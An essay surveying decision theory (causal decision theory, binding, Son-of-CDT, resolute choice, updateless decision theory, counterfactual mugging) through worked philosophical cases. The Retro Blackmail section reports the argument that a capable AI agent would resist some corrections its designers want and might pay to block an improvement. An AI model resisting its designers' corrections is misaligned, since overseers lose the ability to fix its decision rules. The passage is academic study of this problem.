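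Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* defends this view. Lenman's critical review, *Reasons without Humans*, identifies two central claims in the book. The first, Synchronicity, is that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time. The second, Impartiality, is that an agent's beliefs about its own attitudes at other times affect what it ought to do now in the same way as its beliefs about other people's attitudes do.

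A further argument concerns what counts as an option for an agent. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) imagines a hiker who reaches a creek swollen with melted snow. She could get across, but she seriously doubts it. It would be odd to call her irrational for looking for another crossing, even if fording the creek would have been best. Hedden infers that an option must be something the agent both can do and believes it can do. He adds that two agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options, since it would be unfair to criticise one and praise the other for the same conduct.

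In his view, only the decisions an agent can make at that moment meet all these conditions. The agent can decide now on a series of acts, but the series itself is not an option, so only the separate decisions that led to it can be rational or irrational.

Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, applies this to what he calls tragic sequences, which an agent performs one act at a time although it prefers some other possible sequence throughout. In his version of Parfit's Russian nobleman, the young socialist can sign a contract to give $50,000 of his future inheritance to left-wing causes. At 60, now a conservative, he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes. Each self prefers to make its own gift whatever the other does. But the two gifts cancel out, and each self would prefer no gifts to two, so they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

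Whether the nobleman was ever irrational depends on what he believed when he made each decision. If he thought at 20 that he could settle what he would do at 60 but left the matter open, he decided badly. If he thought he had no such control, it was reasonable to give early and to give again at 60. He may also have resolved at 20 to make only the first gift, wrongly expecting the resolution to last. In the last two cases, he wasted $100,000 without making an irrational decision.

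Critics have objected that rational people need some stability over time. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons without Persons* gives the example of a university degree, which seems to require a lasting commitment to a field of study. A defender can answer that a student who has passed half her courses usually has good reasons now to take the rest. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* makes the narrower claim that at least one requirement applies over time, namely that people should fill in the details of their partial plans. Even if this is right, it does not follow that people must carry out a plan they now have good reason to drop, which is what the cases of conflict are about.

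### An intention does not bind

DiGiovanni uses time-slice rationality in an online essay to argue against updateless choice. He considers Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where an agent does best if the predictor expects it to leave the $1,000 behind. An agent that has not yet seen the boxes might intend to leave the money, but this intention does not force its later self to do so. According to DiGiovanni, it does not oblige the later self either, any more than declaring support for a social norm obliges other people to follow it. If the earlier self can fix the later act, it should, but it would then be binding itself, which time-slice rationality already recommends.

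Supporters of updateless choice often say that rational agents are the ones who win, and that agents who leave the $1,000 win more. DiGiovanni asks which self wins. The earlier self wins if the predictor expects it to leave the money. The later self can already see whether the million is there, so it can only gain or lose $1,000. Their shared goal makes no difference, because the later self cannot make the million more likely. The policy of leaving the money has the highest expected payoff only for someone who does not know what the boxes hold, so judging the later self by that payoff assumes the point in dispute.

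Ordinary intentions do seem to work, however. People go to the gym as they planned, and they keep secrets when they could get away with telling them. DiGiovanni thinks this is usually because nothing relevant has changed since they formed the intention, or because the later self has its own motives. For example, someone who has promised to keep a secret will feel guilty if they tell it. He finds it hard to imagine feeling worse about taking two boxes whose contents he can see. This is a guess about human psychology, and some people may be better at keeping such intentions than he expects.

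He also warns that people may overestimate the effect of their intentions. Suppose a good predictor knew that someone could easily change their mind. If that person then leaves the $1,000 out of loyalty to their earlier intention, they give up the money without having had the benefit of a commitment.

This part of the defence works only if the later self knows more than the earlier one. It does not help with Newcomb Insurance or with the buyer who pays $0.20 to avoid his own purchase, because in those cases the agent learns nothing important between its choices. The defender must then rely on the argument from control alone.

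### Satan's Apple

The argument from control is harder to defend when all the selves want the same thing and no predictor can be blamed. In Satan's Apple, for example, God expels Eve from Eden if she accepts infinitely many pieces of an apple. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) presents the original version without numerical values. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10.

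The first n pieces together are worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so Eve would have about 0.999 if she stopped after ten. If she accepts them all, she ends up at −9, nine units worse than if she had refused them all.

She reaches this result by reasoning that looks correct at every step. Let s be the total value of the other pieces she accepts. Her choice about the first piece then looks like this:

| | She accepts finitely many others | She accepts infinitely many others |
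|---|---|---|
| Accept the first piece | s + 1/2 | s + 1/2 − 10 |
| Refuse the first piece | s | s − 10 |

Accepting is better by 1/2 in both columns, because adding one piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. The same holds for every other piece, with its own value in place of 1/2. The argument requires infinitely many pieces. If there were only 100 and God expelled Eve for accepting all of them, she would accept 99 and refuse the last.

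Eve has considered her later choices, and accepting the next piece is still better whatever they turn out to be. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a man who carelessly ignores his later choices. A bank keeps offering him ten numbered roubles, provided that he burns the lowest-numbered one he holds. He gains nine roubles each time, but after infinitely many offers he has burned every note. His mistake was to value each offer by itself, since nine more roubles are worth nothing to someone who will burn them all.

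If she had to choose all her pieces at once, she could compare whole selections, so she would not have to accept every piece. No selection would be best, since she could always add another piece to a finite one, but she could pick some large finite number of pieces. She could do the same if she could bind herself before the first offer.

Without binding, what she should do depends on whether she thinks one choice will influence the others. If she is sure that accepting the first piece would lead her to accept them all, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But the influence has to be extremely reliable. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out that if refusing the first piece still left an independent chance of one in ten million that she would accept each later piece, then over infinitely many offers she would accept infinitely many pieces with probability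 1.

Planning to stop after a million pieces doesn't help either, because when Satan offers the next one, Eve is free to revise the plan and has a reason to do so. Arntzenius and colleagues therefore conclude that Eve is rationally required to accept every piece if she is always certain that her present choice has no influence on later ones.

They try to make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles. Each adviser decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. Adviser 37 knows that his decision cannot affect the others, so he should accept piece 37 for her. All the others should do the same, and Eve is out of Eden although none of them has given bad advice. (An evidential adviser who thought the others were like him might refuse, taking his refusal as a sign that they would refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues are causalists and reject this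 reasoning.)

They could have added a further rule that condemns the whole series of choices, but they think it could not motivate anyone, because people face decisions one at a time. On their account, Eve does badly because she cannot bind herself, which is a misfortune and not a failure of reason. They do expect an agent to use whatever control it has. If forming an intention at the start would make good later choices more likely, it would be irrational not to form one.

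### Meacham's objection

Meacham generalizes this conclusion into what he calls the Binding Principle, which says that a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne do not put it this way in their paper, but they confirmed to Meacham that they meant this.

A causalist who adopts the Binding Principle to explain away Satan's Apple loses a useful reply to evidentialists. Evidential agents expect to get richer than causal agents in Newcomb's problem, and causalists often reply that evidential agents do badly in other cases, such as the transparent boxes or the baseball bets. But evidential agents that can bind themselves do well in both of those cases, so the principle excuses their failures. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor made her prediction before the agent was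 born, the causal agent has no such excuse. Binding could not affect that prediction, so the agent would take both boxes and get only $1,000 even if it could bind itself. The causalist can still say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people.

Meacham also thinks the principle is false. Binding gives an agent extra acts, so a case with binding is a different decision problem. He compares adding binding to adding a coin toss to Death in Damascus. If Death cannot foresee how the coin will land, the man can use it to choose a city and has a 50% chance of survival, whereas without it he has almost no chance. The coin would be useful to him, but that doesn't show whether a decision rule gives good advice to a man without one. Knowing everything would also be useful, and we still expect a decision rule to work for people who don't.

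He accepts the weaker claim that if no rule could avoid a bad result without binding, it would be unfair to hold that result against any particular rule. But some rules avoid the disaster without binding, including one of his own and several versions of resolute choice. Eve could follow such a rule and stop after accepting a finite number of pieces, although she would remain free to go on.

A defender can reply that any rule that keeps Eve in Eden must recommend acts that are each worse for her, holding her other choices fixed. To stay, she must refuse infinitely many pieces, and each refusal makes her slightly worse off without affecting whether she stays. Meacham's objection succeeds against the claim that Eve's loss was unavoidable, but it does not refute the view that a rule should never recommend such an act, whatever the combined result of the series.

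### Do losses across time count against a rule?

A defender who says they don't has to give up some well-known arguments. Suppose someone prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple. They start with one of each. They pay 10 cents to swap the cherry pie for a second blueberry, another 10 to swap a blueberry for an apple, and another 10 to swap an apple for a cherry. They now have the pies they started with and 30 cents less. Philosophers call this a money pump and often use it to show that such circular preferences are irrational.

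Hedden gives up this argument but still holds that circular preferences are irrational, and he suggests that this is because no set of reasons could support them. If there is more reason to want apple than blueberry, and more reason to want blueberry than cherry, there cannot also be more reason to want cherry than apple. He compares a predictable loss to a symptom that can come from different diseases or from none. On this view, we should examine an agent's preferences when we see such a loss, but in Eve's case there is nothing wrong with them.

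*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* also connects the two cases. Eve is vulnerable to a money pump even though her preferences have no obvious defect. The paper concludes that money pump arguments are invalid if neither binding nor a better account of deliberation can solve the problem.

Besides undermining money-pump arguments, time-slice rationality conflicts with treating conditioning as a basic requirement, because conditioning relates an agent's beliefs at one time to its beliefs at another. Philosophers often defend conditioning by showing that people who update in any other way can be led into a series of bets that is certain to lose. A defender of time-slice rationality who rejects all such arguments is at least consistent, but it would be much harder to justify using them against circular preferences while ignoring them when they count against CDT.

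Critics can also question the comparison with a Prisoner's Dilemma. The two prisoners want different things, as do the nobleman at 20 and the nobleman at 60, so it is not surprising that they do badly together. Eve wants the same thing throughout, and so does the agent in Newcomb Insurance. If all the choices serve one aim and the result is bad by that aim, it is natural to suspect the rule that produced them. The advisers in their cubicles share an aim and still get a bad result, but they all follow the same causal rule, and a critic may think that is why they fail.

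### Why not simply pay?

The disagreement is easiest to see in Parfit's hitchhiker. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines that the agent in the desert could set up a bomb that would blow off its arm in the city if it did not pay the driver. The agent would want to do this even at considerable expense, so Carlsmith asks why it should not save itself the trouble and just pay.

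DiGiovanni answers with another story. Your mother, who cares about your survival at least as much as you do, meets you and the driver after you reach the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that your mother burn $5. Nothing bad will happen if your mother refuses. She would have given far more to save you, but you are already safe, so she has no reason to burn the money. DiGiovanni thinks that your later self is in the same position. The bomb would give that self a reason to pay, because paying would save its arm, but without the bomb it doesn't have that reason.

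One important difference between the stories is that your rescue never depended on what your mother would do. Suppose instead that the driver rescues only people whose mothers she expects to burn $5 on arrival. In the desert, you would badly want your mother to be someone who would burn the money, and your mother would want that too. Once you are in the city with her, burning it still cannot help you.

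Someone who thinks that she should keep her $5 even now, but that you should pay your $1,000, must believe that it matters that you are the same person who was in the desert. Time-slice rationality denies exactly this. Someone who thinks that she should burn the money rejects the argument from control even between different people, so for them personal identity is not the issue. (Burning money also removes most of the pull of gratitude, which may explain some people's feeling that the hitchhiker should pay.)

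A neutral reader can accept that a bad series of choices does not prove any one of them irrational. To conclude that CDT is not at fault, the defender must add that a decision rule only has to find the act with the best effects at each moment. The critic must add either that a rule should also be judged by what happens over time to agents that follow it, or that a later self has reason to carry out a plan because it is the same agent that made the plan. Neither side's extra premise follows from the facts they agree on, such as that Eve ends up at −9 and would have done better if she had bound herself.

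They also largely agree about what an agent should do while it can still change its later self. DiGiovanni allows that it might be reasonable for an earlier self to convince itself that updateless choice is rational, even if it isn't. He doubts that this justifies every use of the idea, since in some cases there was never an earlier self that could have wanted to make the commitment.

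## What a causal agent would rewrite itself into

CDT does badly in some cases, but a defender can reply that a causal agent able to change its later self in any way it likes will foresee those cases and repair itself. If the repaired agent did as well as any agent could, it would hardly matter in practice whether it had started with the right rule.

Rewriting also has an advantage over threats and penalties, because an agent that has securely rewritten its decision rule has no wish to undo the commitment later. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a causal agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem and pays $100 for an assistant to threaten to shoot it if it takes both boxes. After the prediction, the agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believed that the predictor had foreseen this and left box B empty.

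### Choosing among successor programs

Suppose that at 7 in the morning a causal agent gains the power to replace its program with any other. It evaluates each possible program r by CDT's usual formula, with the installation as the act:

Value of installing r = Σ P(s) × U(r, s)

Here, s covers everything the installation cannot affect. If someone inspects r and predicts what it will do, that prediction is an effect of installing r, so it differs from one program to another. A prediction based on an earlier copy of the agent belongs to s, and its probability stays the same whichever program the agent installs.

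At 9 o'clock, two predictors will each play Newcomb's problem with the successor. The early predictor scanned the agent at 6, and the late predictor will scan it at 8. Both are always right. The early predictor is no worse informed, because she has worked out from her scan what the agent will do at 7 and therefore which program it will be running at 9. Let p be the agent's probability, at 7, that the early predictor expects it to take one box. Causal reasoning then gives these values:

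| Successor's choice | Game with the early predictor | Game with the late predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | p × $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $1,000 |

A successor that takes one box is worth $999,000 more than one that takes both against the late predictor. Against the early predictor, the successor that takes both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The agent therefore installs a program that takes one box in the late predictor's game and both in the early predictor's.

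This program is an instance of Son-of-CDT, the rule that a causal agent would install if it could install any rule. Arbital describes it in terms of logical decision theory, a family of rules under which an agent chooses as if it controlled the output of its decision procedure, including in other people's predictions of it. Son-of-CDT appears to follow logical decision theory for correlations that arise after the rewrite and CDT for those that arose before it. This result is informal and assumes that predictors care only about what the agent does, not how it reasons.

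The agent does not need a list of the problems its successor will face. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) state a general rule for the successor: always do what would have been best by the causal reasoning available at the moment of the rewrite. The successor keeps the agent's preferences and its standpoint at 7 o'clock.

The next table compares what three kinds of agent actually receive.

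| Agent | Early predictor pays | Late predictor pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Installs Son-of-CDT at 7 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Disposed from the start to take one box in both games | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

The ranking does not depend on perfect predictors. If each is right 99% of the time, the expected totals are $22,000, $1,001,000 and $1,980,000.

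At 7 o'clock the causal agent can see that agents disposed from the start to take one box end up with $2,000,000. It still declines to install a program that takes one box in both games, because the early predictor has already scanned it and no edit can change what she found. If the agent expects her box to be empty, it calculates that installing that program is worth $1,000,000 and installing Son-of-CDT is worth $1,001,000. If it expects her box to be full, the figures are $2,000,000 and $2,001,000. Either way it gains $1,000 by choosing Son-of-CDT, and because she foresaw this choice, her box is empty. An evidential agent would treat its choice of program as evidence about her prediction, and would prefer to take one box in both games.

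Soares and Fallenstein apply the same reasoning to an agent that is about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. If the agent can rewrite itself before the copying, it installs a program that cooperates, because the copy will then run the same program and both will get 2. If its first chance comes after the copying, it leaves itself unchanged and defects, because it treats the copy's edit as independent of its own, even though an exact copy in the same situation will make the same edit. The agent's goals are the same in both cases, but only an edit made before the copying causally affects the copy.

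A successor that follows Son-of-CDT will not later move the cut-off. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any further agents it creates will refer back to the moment when the first causal agent wrote the code. Suppose that at noon the successor considers adopting noon as its new cut-off. It would then take both boxes from anyone who had scanned it between 7 and noon, which, by the standard it inherited, would cost it almost a million dollars each time. It rejects the change for much the same reason that a realistic agent refuses to change its utility function.

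### Where the cut-off falls

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, considers a causal agent that can add an exception to its own code, so that it takes only box B in Newcomb's problem and otherwise reasons as before. The agent benefits if it makes this edit before the prediction, but Yudkowsky does not claim that it would choose this edit, since it might prefer another program.

Yudkowsky then describes two imaginary agents. Gloria always makes the choice with the best outcome, given how others respond to the sort of choice she makes. Reena is a causal agent who can make resolutions that she is sure to keep. Because Reena does not know which problems she will face, she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do in all of them. He concludes that this resolution turns Reena wholly into Gloria.

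That conclusion holds only for predictions not already made from an earlier state of Reena. If she makes her resolution at 7, causal reasoning favours making an exception for the early predictor and taking the second box, which Gloria would leave behind. Yudkowsky allows for this exception in a comment under his January 2008 post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. He says that a causal agent that starts up on 11 July 2018 would depart from CDT in Newcomb-like problems that resulted from causal interactions with it after that date, and would follow CDT in all others.

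The cut-off is start-up for an agent that rewrites itself as soon as it starts running, and later for an agent that gains the ability later or delays using it. If the agent in the example waited until 8:30, the late predictor would already have scanned it, so the agent would install a program that takes both boxes in both games. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), compares this to a gradual loss of values, because a causal agent stops taking account of more and more events as it loses the ability to affect them. Becoming Son-of-CDT prevents further loss but does not restore what the agent has already lost.

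The cut-off depends on whether the prediction depends causally on the rewrite, so describing it by date or time alone, as people often do, is convenient but inaccurate. Suppose the early predictor waits until 8:59 to make her prediction but uses only her scan from 6. She predicts almost two hours after the rewrite, but she would have made the same prediction whatever the agent had installed, so the successor takes both boxes. Similarly, a prediction made on Mars two minutes after a rewrite on Earth cannot depend on the rewrite, because light takes at least three minutes to travel from Earth to Mars.

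The successor may also take one box when the predictor holds a scan from before the rewrite. It does so if she compares that scan with a new one and would change her prediction if the two disagreed, because the rewrite then affects what she predicts.

The agent may be unsure what information a predictor used. Let w be the probability that an accurate predictor examined the new program, and assume the predictor otherwise relied on old information. Installing a program that takes one box then causes an expected gain of w × $1,000,000 and gives up $1,000, so it is worthwhile if w is above one in a thousand. So in Newcomb's problem, the causal agent takes both boxes only if it is almost certain that the predictor's information does not depend on the rewrite.

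### Retro Blackmail

The cut-off matters more in a case that Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, which builds on a simpler story about a wealthy AI agent that trades stocks. A researcher who has the agent's source code can predict its behaviour perfectly. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending him $100 million. He is very risk-averse, so he will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay.

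Once the virus is released, a causal agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. But if the agent can rewrite itself before he obtains its code, it will make itself refuse to pay. He will read the new code and not release the virus, so self-modification solves the problem.

In Retro Blackmail, the researcher has the agent's original source code. The agent knows this and gets a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. He knows about this chance, but he has to predict from the original code how the agent will use it, so the actual edit doesn't affect his prediction.

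Let d be the agent's probability that he will release the virus. By causal reasoning, d is the same whether or not the agent installs the refusal, so its expected losses are:

Install the refusal: d × $150 million

Keep paying: d × $100 million

Installing the refusal looks worse to the agent by d × $50 million, so the agent does not install it. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million. An agent whose original code would have led it to install the refusal loses nothing, because the researcher foresees that and never releases the virus.

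Soares and Fallenstein point out that the causal agent might even pay to avoid the improvement. If it is sure the virus is coming, it would pay $49 million to stop someone from installing the refusal. It would then expect to lose $149 million in total, still less than $150 million.

An earlier rewrite would not help. Suppose the agent rewrites itself on its first day, and the researcher steals the original file a year later. The rewrite does not change that file, even though it comes before the theft. Son-of-CDT therefore refuses to pay a blackmailer who read its new code but pays one who relied on the original. The same would be true if the agent chose a whole policy instead of a single act, as long as it judged policies only by their causal effects from the time of the choice.

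To refuse, the agent would have to reason that the researcher is predicting an instance of the agent's own program, which will reach the same conclusion about the patch as the agent does. Soares and Fallenstein favour this kind of reasoning but concede that no one has a fully satisfactory formal account of it.

The agent's designers, by contrast, choose the original code that the researcher reads, so causal reasoning alone would lead them to write an agent that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers cannot rely on a capable system to correct its own decision rule, because it would resist some of the corrections they would want. The example supports this for idealised agents, but it requires a blackmailer who can predict how a program will edit itself and who ignores the edited version. The agent would install the refusal after all if it thought he was more than one-third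 likely to check the new code and was sure he would attack otherwise, because its expected loss would then fall below $100 million.

### Does the wish to rewrite a rule count against it?

Critics often object that CDT does not recommend itself. Carlsmith, who rejects CDT on other grounds, thinks this argument needs further support, because it can be rational to become almost anything if someone powerful enough rewards it. If a superintelligence paid millions to anyone who believed that Paris was in Ohio, acquiring the belief might be worthwhile, but the belief would still be false.

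Yudkowsky makes the same concession with a story about a parent who can edit her own program. A superintelligence offers her box A, which contains $1,000, and box B, which contains $2,000. It will kill her daughter unless she chooses between them alphabetically. It monitors her thoughts, so taking box A to save her daughter does not satisfy it. She has to install a program that makes this one choice alphabetically, without considering the consequences. Yudkowsky thinks that she should, and that her wish to do so does not discredit the rule of maximising expected utility.

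A decision rule isn't rational just because an agent following it would choose to keep it. For example, an agent that always takes the first option in alphabetical order would choose alphabetical decision theory over causal or logical decision theory.

A narrower version of the argument considers only fair problems. For Yudkowsky, a problem is fair if the agent's payoff depends on what it chooses, or would choose, and not on how it arrives at the choice. This rules out the story of the alphabetical boxes but allows Newcomb's problem, because the predictor fills box B for anyone who will take only that box, whatever their reasons. (Yudkowsky has to drop a detail from Nozick's original version, in which the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who will decide by tossing a coin.) According to Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise hold that the rationality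 of a pattern of behaviour depends on how good it is for the agent.

Causalists reject this way of measuring rationality. Gibbard and Harper argued that if someone predicts irrational behaviour well and rewards it richly, irrational people will get rich. The philosopher James Joyce gives a similar answer through two characters, Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who leaves it. Rachel can admit that she wishes she were like Irene and still think Irene chose badly, because she is wishing for Irene's options. Irene chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Rachel chooses between nothing and $1,000.

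On Yudkowsky's analysis, causalists in effect count a problem as fair only if the payoff depends on acts the agent has actually performed. A causal agent never has a reason to replace its rule in such problems, so each side's definition of fairness favours the rule it already accepts. Yudkowsky's best case for the wider definition is Parfit's hitchhiker. He imagines a driver who would spend $20 on food and fuel to rescue someone and hopes to receive $100. She wants to make a profit, not to reward irrational people. This answers Gibbard and Harper's complaint but not Joyce's point, because the hitchhiker in the city, like Rachel, can no longer affect what the other person has done.

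Even if the causalist's reply is correct and CDT is the right theory of rational choice, a causal agent will stop using CDT if it cares only about outcomes and expects to meet predictors who will examine its successor. An agent that valued causal reasoning for its own sake might keep using it, but most defenders of CDT do not assume such a preference. They therefore need one account of how a rational agent chooses and another of the program it would want to run. Arbital counts this against CDT, since logical decision theory uses a single account for both. But the two accounts are consistent, and the alphabetical rule is simpler than either theory.

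The reply also does not support the claim that CDT can repair itself. An agent that adopts Son-of-CDT receives $999,000 less in the example with two predictors than an agent disposed to take one box in both games, and it remains open to Retro Blackmail. A defender can say that these losses needed no repair, because nothing the agent could do at 7 would have caused a better result. But this repeats the argument from control, so the ability to self-modify has not given the defender a new answer to these cases.

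In his comment, Yudkowsky observes that self-modification lets one of a causal agent's selves win the conflict between them without removing its source. In the example, the self at 7 o'clock imposes its standpoint on every later self. If the agent could have rewritten itself just before the scan at 6, it would have installed a program that took one box in both games, and it would have received $2,000,000. Under CDT, the self at 7 prevails only because the agent gained the power to edit its program then.

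## Choosing a whole policy from an earlier standpoint

A causal agent that rewrites itself at 7 o'clock makes its later selves act on the standpoint it had at 7. Several philosophers and programmers have proposed that an agent should act on an earlier standpoint without rewriting itself. It would choose one plan for all its selves, and each self would do its part because the plan is best from that standpoint, even where a fresh calculation favours something else. Selves that follow the same plan have no conflict, so none has to spend money on contracts, threats or locks.

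### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a proposal of this kind, called resolute choice, in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A sophisticated agent picks the best plan among those its later selves will follow anyway. A resolute agent instead adopts the best of all the available plans and carries it out, although it remains free to do something else.

The main argument for resolute choice is practical. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a resolute agent decides in the desert to pay the $1,000 and later does, so it gets the benefit of binding itself without paying to be bound. Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, an agent that resolves to take one box before the prediction does not need a $300,000 contract to bind it.

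This leaves open why the self in the city should stick to the plan. David Gauthier's 1994 article *Assure and Threaten* proposes that an agent should keep to a plan as long as doing so leaves it better off than it would have expected to be if it had never adopted the plan. The hitchhiker should therefore pay, because paying leaves it with $999,000, and without the plan it would probably have died. A firm that has threatened a price war should not start one once its rival has entered the market, because the war would leave it worse off than if it had never made the threat. Gauthier therefore thinks it rational to keep an assurance but not to carry out a threat that has failed. This gives the later self a reason to cooperate, but a rival who knows that the firm reasons this way will ignore the threat.

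Resolute choice also requires the agent to have made a plan earlier. An agent that finds Newcomb's two transparent boxes already full, and has never thought about such a case, has no plan to keep.

### Cohesive expected utility

Meacham answered the Binding Principle with a rule under which the agent does whatever it would have bound itself to do at the start, whether or not it ever considered the matter.

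Let S be a strategy that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Its cohesive expected utility is:

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

The sum runs over all the ways w that the world might be. Here iu(w) is the utility the agent initially gave to w, and ic(w : S) is the probability it initially gave to w on the supposition that it follows strategy S. That supposition can be evidential or causal, so the rule has two versions. The agent finds the strategy with the highest score and performs the act this strategy assigns to its present problem.

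Choosing a policy this way differs from keeping a resolution because the agent needs no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. It can work out the best policy for the first time when it is already looking at the two full boxes. From its initial standpoint, a policy of leaving the $1,000 makes it very likely that the predictor will fill box B, so the agent leaves the money.

The agent still uses what it has learned, because a strategy takes the agent's current beliefs as an input. For example, the agent might use its initial beliefs to choose the rule "take an umbrella if the sky is dark", then use its current beliefs to judge whether the sky is dark.

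Resolute choice can be stricter than cohesive expected utility. If Eve resolves to accept only the first hundred pieces of Satan's apple, resolute choice requires her to stop there, while cohesive expected utility only permits her to stop at some point. Since no strategy is best, Meacham lets the agent follow any strategy whose value comes close enough to the upper limit. Whichever piece Satan offers, some acceptable strategy includes taking it, so Eve could take every piece without breaking the rule at any single step.

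Meacham also gives a second formula, which uses the agent's current utilities and its best estimate of what its initial beliefs were:

CoEU₂(S) = Σ cr(icᵢ) × Σ icᵢ(w : S) × u(w)

Here cr(icᵢ) is the agent's current probability that its initial beliefs were icᵢ, and u is its current utility function. If the initial utilities of Parfit's Russian nobleman are his ideals as a young socialist, then under the first formula he should give the land away when he is older, but under the second he may keep it. So the second formula removes conflicts that come from new information or lost causal power, but not those that come from new values.

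Some critics have asked Meacham why anyone should do what seemed reasonable by their initial beliefs instead of their current ones. He replies that the objection is circular. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs, the critic has presupposed the standard theory. If it means following the cohesive rule, the agent is already doing what is reasonable by its current beliefs. The reply is fair, but it shows only that the rule is not contradictory. Meacham's positive argument for the rule rests on how well its verdicts match our intuitions about particular cases.

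### Updateless decision theory

The programmer Wei Dai reached a similar idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) by treating the agent as an algorithm that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and must return an output. The agent regards the universe as a larger program that runs this algorithm somewhere inside it. A predictor who simulates the agent runs the same algorithm, or a logically equivalent one, so the agent's choice of output also determines what the simulation returns. Other writers later named the proposal updateless decision theory (UDT).

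In its developed form, the procedure has four steps:

1. Fix a prior over the ways the world might be and a utility for each complete history.
2. List every map from possible observations to acts.
3. Score each map by its expected utility under the prior, including the effects of being an agent that others can predict will follow it.
4. Take the map with the highest score, look up the present observation, and perform the act it gives.

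McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the third step as a formula. If M(f, E) is the probability of history E when the agent implements map f, then:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

This calculation doesn't use anything the agent has observed. The observation matters only in the last step. McAllister notes that an agent that remembers the best map never has to repeat the calculation.

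An updateless agent takes into account every prediction that depends on its algorithm, no matter when the prediction was made. If the predictor scanned the agent before the rewrite, son-of-CDT takes both boxes, while an updateless agent takes one box as long as the prediction still tracks what its algorithm would do.

### Choosing acts or whole maps

Wei Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, did not compare whole maps. On receiving an observation, the agent asked which act would be best as a response to that observation, judged by the prior. In 2010 he noticed that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself, and he proposed choosing the whole map at once, which became UDT 1.1. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, state the two rules in a form that comes to this:

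UDT 1.0: on seeing o, choose the act a with the highest E[U | I do a on seeing o]

UDT 1.1: choose the map f with the highest E[U | I follow f]

They illustrate the difference with a game. An agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks it to press again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. The agent knows these rules throughout.

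Let g be the prior probability that the agent presses green on its other turn. If the agent considers one turn at a time and holds g fixed, green is worth 10g dollars and red is worth 5 × (1 − g), so it presses red whenever g is below one third. It may do this on both turns and end up with $5. Its two selves have the same aim, but they settle on the worse of two stable patterns because each expects the other to press red. An agent that compares whole policies has four options (green twice, red twice, and the two mixtures), and it picks green twice, which pays $10.

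The problem arises only because the agent can tell its turns apart. If the experimenter did not announce which turn it was, the agent would observe the same thing on both turns, so a single choice would determine both actions, and UDT 1.0 would also press green.

### Counterfactual mugging

In the examples so far, the self that carries out the plan usually gains something from it. The hitchhiker who pays is alive, and the agent that leaves $1,000 behind gets $1 million. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the self that carries out the plan gains nothing.

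Omega, a being who predicts perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent first hears about the game after the toss, when Omega tells it that the coin landed tails and asks for the money. The agent and Omega will never meet again.

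| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If Omega always predicts correctly, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, an agent that pays earns 5,000q − 50 dollars on average and one that refuses earns 5,000 × (1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above 0.505.

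Yet the self that sees tails only loses by paying. A causal agent refuses because paying has no good effect. An evidential agent refuses too, because it already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying is no evidence that it will get the $10,000. If either agent heard of the game before the toss and before Omega predicted its choice, it would sign a contract that fined it $1,000 for refusing. Paying also fails Gauthier's test, since the agent that pays is $100 worse off than if it had never had such a policy. An updateless agent pays because it selects the policy worth $4,950 in expectation.

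A symmetrical version of the problem removes one argument for refusing. However the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, while one that always refuses gains nothing. The refuser can still argue, in either case, that handing over $100 would not cause Omega to pay. But it can no longer argue that the policy of paying benefits only a self that does not exist, because that policy would make the actual self $9,900 richer.

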